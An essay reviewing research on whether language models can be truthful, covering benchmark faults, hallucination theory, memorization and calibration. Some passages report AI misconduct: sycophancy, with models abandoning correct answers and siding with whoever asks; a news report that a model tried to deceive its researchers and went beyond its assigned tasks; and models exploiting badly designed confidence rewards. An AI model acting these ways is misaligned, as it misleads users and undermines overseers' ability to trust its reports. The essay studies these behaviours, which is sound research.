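A model can give truthful answers of this kind without checking anything. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, Owain Evans, who worked on both TruthfulQA and *Truthful AI*, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly denies that Fermat's theorem is false. He is confident that the chatbot did not evaluate the proof before answering, and most people who accept the theorem haven't evaluated it either.

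Post-training also avoids the argument about the word "truthfully". The word does not have to refer to anything outside the text if the people who write and rate the answers can check them against the world. Sobieszek and Price excluded further training from their discussion of what a user can do with a prompt, so their conclusion about prompting may hold for GPT-3 but have little bearing on chatbots. However, a model trained on ratings learns what raters reward, which may be something other than truth.

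### Faults in the benchmark

High scores on TruthfulQA have become hard to interpret. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by choosing the odd one out. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions.

The benchmark's creators responded with the revised version, which offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, and the creators took this as a sign that the extra options had not been helping the models. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone scores 50 per cent with two options and at most about 20 per cent with five or six.

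The revised version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. It picked out true answers 68.9 per cent of the time without seeing the questions. The number of negative words helped the classifier most, and Namjoo and colleagues accept that this is partly unavoidable, since the right response to a myth is often to deny it. Models may also have seen the test. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47 per cent of it online.

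These faults mostly inflate scores, so they do little to undermine the 2021 finding that GPT-3 did badly, but they make it risky to conclude from a high score that a current model is truthful.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Many researchers blame human ratings for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of ratings that Anthropic had collected, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, which is the danger Evans and colleagues had described.

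Ratings may not be the main cause, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, they disputed the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The base models switched 59 to 78 per cent of the time and the finished models 43 to 68 per cent, and each finished model switched less often than its own base. In another test, users described their political or philosophical views and then asked for the model's opinion. Agreement with the user rose from about 72 per cent in the base models to between 92 and 94 per cent in the finished ones.

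Most of that rise came when developers trained the models on example answers, before preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The base models' results are less certain because Yang and colleagues had to discard many incoherent replies. A model that changes its answer under pressure may also have had low confidence in it from the start.

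Studies disagree on whether larger models are more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison of 17 models in which size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to sycophancy, while training meant to align them with human wishes made them more sycophantic. Post-training can evidently make a model more truthful about common misconceptions while also making it more likely to agree with the user on matters of opinion.

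### Looking things up

The priming limit did hold for events after training. If a model has no information about the 2022 Olympics, rewording the question won't supply any. A search engine can, because software adds the pages it finds to the prompt for the model to read. OpenAI had already built such a system, a version of GPT-3 with a text-based web browser, when Sobieszek and Price's paper came out. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that every size of this system beat every size of ordinary GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, both in the share of answers that were true and in the share that were both true and informative. The second share also grew with model size, which it had not done for GPT-3.

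Lin and colleagues noted that a model that searches the web must avoid unreliable pages, and Evans and colleagues expected this to become harder as AI systems wrote more of the web. Even a citation to a reliable page did not guarantee an accurate answer, because the model could misreport what the page said. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21 per cent of the time, about half GPT-3's rate.

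A model's difficulty in answering as itself has turned out to be partly practical. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-J, an open base model, whether it was an artificial intelligence, it answered no. Chatbots now usually get this right because developers give them a description of themselves, in post-training or in hidden instructions. That description can include the model's name and maker, but it gives the model no special access to how it produced a particular answer.

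### Knowing the truth and saying it

Most of the early arguments concerned whether a model could have the truth available at all. Recent failures often involve what a model does with the truth when it has it. Ren and colleagues' test of honesty under pressure measured such failures, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers they had given moments before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes work on 11 models, which sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking in 48 per cent of cases. If a model had any view of who was right in those cases, it contradicted that view when answering one of the two parties.

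In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so greater ability had not made it more honest. Sobieszek and Price had predicted that later models would say false things because they could not tell which statements were true, but a model that deceives someone, in the ordinary sense of the word, must be able to tell.

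## Whether facts can be learned without error

Sobieszek and Price thought that a model would get many facts wrong even when asked in the right way, and that its successors would too. They reasoned that facts, unlike skills, mostly don't follow rules.

### Facts without a rule

Sobieszek and Price began from the idea that a model can predict text well only by compressing it. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are more possible texts of 18 tokens than atoms in the universe, so no model can store a separate probability for each. It has to find regularities that cover many texts. They concluded that a model can learn to give the right continuation only if right continuations form a pattern in language, and they called this the regularity limit. They thought it explained why GPT-3 could write code and translate, since a compact procedure covers endless cases.

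A program a few lines long can add any two numbers, but no rule can produce facts like the birthplaces of British politicians. A model has to memorize them one by one, and Sobieszek and Price expected its memory to be "fuzzy and error-ridden".

Sobieszek and Price gave the example of GPT-3's mistake about John Prescott's birthplace. In their view, GPT-3 had learned that a biography names a town at that point, and that the town should have some connection with the person. Text connects Prescott far more with Hull, his constituency, than with Prestatyn, where he was born, so GPT-3 wrote Hull. It also gave a year of birth that was wrong but close. Errors like these follow the associations in the training text, so a reader who knows a little about Prescott may well believe them. Sobieszek and Price thought that people would be better off if models made random errors.

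Arbitrary facts are hard to compress. A list of 10,000 birthdays takes about 85,000 bits, because each is one of 365 days, and no program will make it much shorter. This doesn't mean a model can learn them only approximately, since a printed list of birthdays is just as hard to compress and still records each one exactly. The huge number of possible texts doesn't mean that either, because there are far fewer facts than texts. Whether a model learns a fact exactly should depend on the model's capacity and how often it has seen the fact.

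Sobieszek and Price also remarked that GPT-3 was so good at trivia that anyone who correctly answered very obscure questions was probably a machine. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its memory for facts was its great weakness.

### Facts seen only once

A year later, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) formalized and proved part of the premise. They asked how often a base model would state falsehoods even if everything in its training text were true. They considered only arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and excluded facts a model can work out from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger.

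They made several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents come independently from one unchanging source, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- Nothing in the training text indicates which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The theorem also applies only to the extent that the model is calibrated, here meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that probability. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives one group of texts too much probability can reduce its loss by giving that group less.

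Under these assumptions, with at least 99 per cent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the once-seen share is the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. This measure comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday notices someone has read were about people who appeared only once, roughly a fifth of the next notices will be about people new to that reader.

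Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The once-seen share is 20 per cent, so about 2,000 of the next 10,000 such statements would give birthdays missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to produce unseen birthdays just as often, and it can only guess the dates. One guess in 365 will be right, so about 1,995 of every 10,000 birthdays it writes will be false.

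These errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model could remember all 2,000 of the once-seen birthdays perfectly and still make these errors, because those birthdays are used only to measure how much the text leaves out.

At this scale, 20 per cent is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the bound subtracts 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods). Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so this term is 300/364, or 0.82, which exceeds 0.20 and leaves no guaranteed minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a later version that allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". It replaces 300/364 with 2/364, about 0.0055, but also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples this second term is about 0.90, which again leaves no guaranteed minimum. For a billion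 examples it is only about 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at a rate of at least about 19 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound could not be much higher. They described an almost perfectly calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its training text and invents the rest, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in that text. Since this model does not blur the facts it has learned, the theorem describes a different source of error from the one Sobieszek and Price had in mind.

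It doesn't explain their own example. Prescott was deputy prime minister for ten years, and many web pages give his birthplace. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if it appears repeatedly. The same is true of the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in many places, yet models were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models might lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else, which is closer to Sobieszek and Price's explanation.

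### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing generation with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the training source, and half are random errors. To use a language model as the judge, one labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They proved that:

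error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training source does.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Twice this rate, minus V/E (1/364) and δ (0), gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

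This connection means that whatever makes valid statements hard to recognize will also make a model generate errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so models get them wrong. Models can also make errors on tasks that have a pattern, if they are poorly suited to handling it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either two or three in each of ten trials, probably because models process tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

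The proof covers any model trained to match the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time, so critics who blamed next-token prediction in particular were too specific.

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. These answers were plausible only because they were dates, whereas Hull was a good guess for anyone who knew Prescott's career. When a model gets an arbitrary fact wrong, its answer seems to follow its associations if it has any, and to be close to random if it has none.

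### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because of how researchers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

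Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised form of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. One example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy and would rank above it on a leaderboard.

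Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). If a model is 90 per cent likely to be right, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 60 per cent, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline.

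Many exams already penalize wrong answers. The newer idea is to tell the model about the penalty, so that it guesses only when guessing is harmless.

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models from late 2025, with and without a simple check. In the check, the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the model declines the question. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

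| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how errors would count, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the researchers used a different version, which picked the better of the two answers.)

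This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but weaker evidence that they are the reason models hallucinate, because the researchers did not train any model under a different scoring rule. Even when told the rule, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something.

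### Why false answers are not inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem is about models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, and developers can train a model not to reproduce them.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample in which a program never hallucinates because it has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because people state birthdays that aren't on its list and it never does. But its confidence could match how often it is right, which is the kind of calibration that matters to someone asking a question. A model can also look facts up, though if the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining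 still rewards a guess.

OpenAI's web page about this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same distinction. It says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

Other researchers think this is too optimistic. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved under nearly the same assumptions that a model cannot avoid hallucinating simply by giving up calibration. Hallucination depends instead on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Any model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, and more training data alone will not prevent it.

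The result depends heavily on what counts as a fact. The framework calls a statement a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, and a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination. The framework also assumes that the model can't tell which unseen statements are facts. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for a sum. A model that writes a correct sum nobody has written before is innovating in the everyday sense without saying anything false. So Das and Srivastava have shown that a model can't safely invent arbitrary facts, but it can still decline to answer or reason out an answer.

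*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also disagrees with OpenAI. It accepts that tests reward guessing, but argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, which the tests only amplify. Some of the arguments for such limits come from computability theory, which a later section discusses.

In reply to the computability arguments, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as rare as desired, though never eliminate them. If hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm must be at fault. But the proof covers data that nobody could realistically collect. One measure of how far real data fall short is the share of facts that appear only once in them. Kalai and Vempala note that this share often stays roughly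 constant as a collection grows, because a larger collection also includes new rare facts. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training text, which may leave more facts appearing only once.

Kalai and Vempala mostly doubted how well their assumptions fit the world. Few facts are completely arbitrary. People tend to eat in the same places, for instance, and a model that learns such habits will guess better than the theorem allows. Documents that contain several facts might also make hallucination less likely. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments have largely confirmed the relation between calibration, hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data.

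### How much a model can remember

How well models remember the facts they have seen depends heavily on how often those facts appeared in training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around ten thousand. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy on those questions fell, so the frequency itself affected accuracy. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rarely mentioned facts.

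Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies that included each person's date of birth, birthplace, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

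A day of the year takes about 8.5 bits to store, so at 2 bits per parameter a birthday needs about four parameters, plus whatever the model uses to identify the person. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold about 41 billion such dates. The model must have stored far less than that, because ordinary text repeats most facts much less often than Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did. Still, lack of space seems an unlikely reason for GPT-3's mistake about Prescott. More probably, its training text had too few mentions of Prestatyn to outweigh the many passages that connect him with Hull.

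If so, Sobieszek and Price were right that models must memorize facts but wrong about why they remember them poorly. A limit on compression would affect every fact, whereas too little repetition affects only the rare ones. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because all the capitals appear many times in training text.

### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test of factual recall with questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. When the original version appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on its main index, which ranges from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty.

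Progress since then has been quick. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a score of 33, and it later listed GPT-6 Astra with 44. The highest accuracy rose from 57 to 67 per cent between the two listings.

In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. One can estimate from the published figures how each model's answers divide.

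| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it answers partially or not at all. The rate is about 69 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent.

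These questions are deliberately hard, so the figures overstate how often models give wrong answers in ordinary use. Some of the questions are public, but that probably hasn't affected the figures much, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

The accuracy figures support the memory part of Sobieszek and Price's premise. Four years after their paper, the best model on this measure still fails to recall about a third of a set of hard facts. The figures don't show why, since a model may have learned a fact imprecisely or never have seen it. But the rise in accuracy within a single year is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy in 2025 because xAI had used more parameters and computation in training, which would fit the research on memory.

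The wrong answers give less support to the premise. Sobieszek and Price expected a model to fill the gaps in its memory with plausible falsehoods. Gemini 4 Carbon has larger gaps than Claude Fable 5.1 but fills far fewer of them this way. How often a model says something false therefore depends both on how much it remembers and on how its developers trained it to handle gaps.

A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon did something harder by getting 59 per cent of the questions right and only 5 per cent wrong. To do that, it must have some way of separating the answers it has learned from those it would have to guess.

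## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

A model that tracked only what is plausible would be unsure whenever many continuations were equally plausible, as with a stranger's birthday. But it would be no less confident in a false answer than in an equally plausible true one. Hull is a very plausible but wrong answer to where John Prescott was born, so such a model should give it about as confidently as it names Paris as the capital of France. If the early arguments were right, a model's confidence should therefore be a poor guide to its mistakes. Researchers can test this by measuring calibration.

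### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90 per cent confidence, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with 60 per cent confidence, and two of them are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

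The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (p − c)²

Here p is the confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60 per cent, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36, or 2.25, so the average over the ten answers is 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

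The table compares this model with two others. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a model gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence in the ten answers | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
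| 60% for all ten | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 20% for all ten | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

A model that gives 60 per cent confidence for every answer and gets six in ten right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this weakness in the measure. A model that gives 20 per cent confidence every time and is right 20 per cent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, although it is usually wrong. It has a better Brier score than the first model because its confidence is, on average, closer to the outcomes.

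### The first tests

In March 2020, before Bender and Koller published their octopus argument, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reported that BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, were calibrated on three language tasks when the test material resembled their training material. But the tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, required little factual knowledge.

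In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's base models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model's probabilities were close to how often the answers were correct on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included example questions.

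When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose it correctly, a model has to judge each of the other answers on its own, whereas ordinary multiple choice only requires it to compare them.

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models write their own answers and judge whether each was true. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities the models gave stayed close to 50 per cent and were poorly calibrated. With examples, the probabilities became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. The models found it harder to judge their own answers than those of smaller models.

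"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) describes training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The model first answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its prediction. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. When trained to make these predictions only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python code and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Its confidence on unfamiliar tasks was often too low, but it responded sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18 per cent chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

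Chatbot users don't normally see probabilities, so the TruthfulQA team also studied confidence stated in words. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for always stating the same confidence and 0.374 for the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its answers. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as constant confidence and worse than the answer probabilities, which scored 0.104. The training therefore carried over only partly to new questions.

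GPT-3 couldn't have done this by copying human writers' confidence, because it struggles with sums that people find easy. Giving it fifty examples in a prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had information about its own reliability and only needed to learn how to express it.

### How prediction produces calibration

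OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions in academic and professional subjects, meaning that its confidence in its answers closely matched how often it was right. Post-training made its calibration much worse but hardly changed its average score on a set of exams, which OpenAI reported as 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after.

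Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, work out in detail why next-token training pushes a base model towards calibration. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to its preferred answer on each of a group of two-choice questions, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average log loss is about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent on all of these questions would reduce the loss to about 0.673. The change is simple, so training should find it.

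They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training will find all the easy adjustments, but have only partial proofs of this. When answers are whole sentences, the model must also be able to tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up saying "Paris" in any wording.

To test the theory, they ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they collected 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even on questions chosen for their difficulty. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found that model size made little difference. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident.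 Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached other answers.

These results contradict the idea that a text predictor would be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. But a critic could reply that the model's confidence still tracks plausibility, which is a good guide to truth wherever writers usually state facts correctly. The model will also be confident in a myth that most writers repeat. So calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that a model checks whether its answers are true.

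### How rewards damage it

Training on rewards gives a model a different incentive. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has 40 per cent. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model chooses the first answer with probability q, its average reward is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

The reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer (q = 1), so training pushes it towards doing that, even though the evidence for that answer is no stronger. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Human ratings can have the same effect when raters consistently prefer one kind of answer.

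Training on human preferences may distort a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly calibrated until they applied one correction, which moved all its probabilities closer to even by the same rule. With two options, the correction turns 99 per cent into about 86 per cent. It largely fixed calibration on three tests.

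The type of post-training also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained on preferences did not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern. But post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested.

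Miscalibration can be severe when it occurs. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave its answer a 100 per cent probability on 22.7 per cent of the questions in a standard exam benchmark. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model's confidence to correct GPT-4o's, which reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from about 0.21 to 0.07.

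### Stated confidence in newer models

For chatbots, asking a model how confident it is may work better than using the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than those probabilities. But stated confidence can also be worse than chance at identifying correct answers. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four families expressed more confidence in answers they had made up than in correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 (chance is 0.5).

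*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that recent models that write out their reasoning before answering state too much confidence on factual questions, even though a linear probe on their activations gives well-calibrated estimates. Training Qwen3-14B to state confidence in line with this internal signal reduced its expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. These results fit Lin and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3 had useful information about its own reliability that it did not express by default.

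Another approach is to reward accurate confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method in which the model states a confidence q with each answer and receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

As in the Brier score, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60 per cent, but only 0.2 if it states 100 per cent. If its chance of being right is p, it gets its highest average score, p², by stating p. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

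*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the Brier penalty matters here. With log loss instead, the same model would earn 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, by giving its best answer and stating 60 per cent confidence, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models do exploit badly designed confidence rewards on realistic data.

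This kind of training may not reduce the number of errors, but it can make them easier to spot. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones and cut the rate of confident errors by more than a factor of ten.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before any reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. It proposes training the two on different targets.

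### Unfamiliar meanings and long answers

A model's confidence is least helpful when the model has no sign that it is missing information. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes tests with questions that depended on special definitions the model had not seen. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, neither stated confidence nor agreement among ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). For common words with a new meaning, the scores were between 0.46 and 0.56. Unlike a made-up word, a common word doesn't look unfamiliar, so nothing signals that its usual meaning is wrong.

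Less is known about how well models judge their long answers. A biography may contain twenty claims, and a reader can't tell which to doubt from one confidence figure for the whole text. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing models several of their own attempts at a question helped them judge short answers more than long ones such as computer programs. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also gives less reason to expect calibration for long answers, because a model can rarely predict the content of a long answer before it starts writing.

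### Kinds of question and particular facts

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". This can't be the whole explanation when developers have trained a model on its own record of right and wrong answers. But even then, the model might be learning only which kinds of question it tends to get right.

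Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of science questions correctly and 30 per cent of history questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, a program that predicts success on every science question and failure on every history question will be right 75 per cent of the time, without any information about whether the model knows a particular fact.

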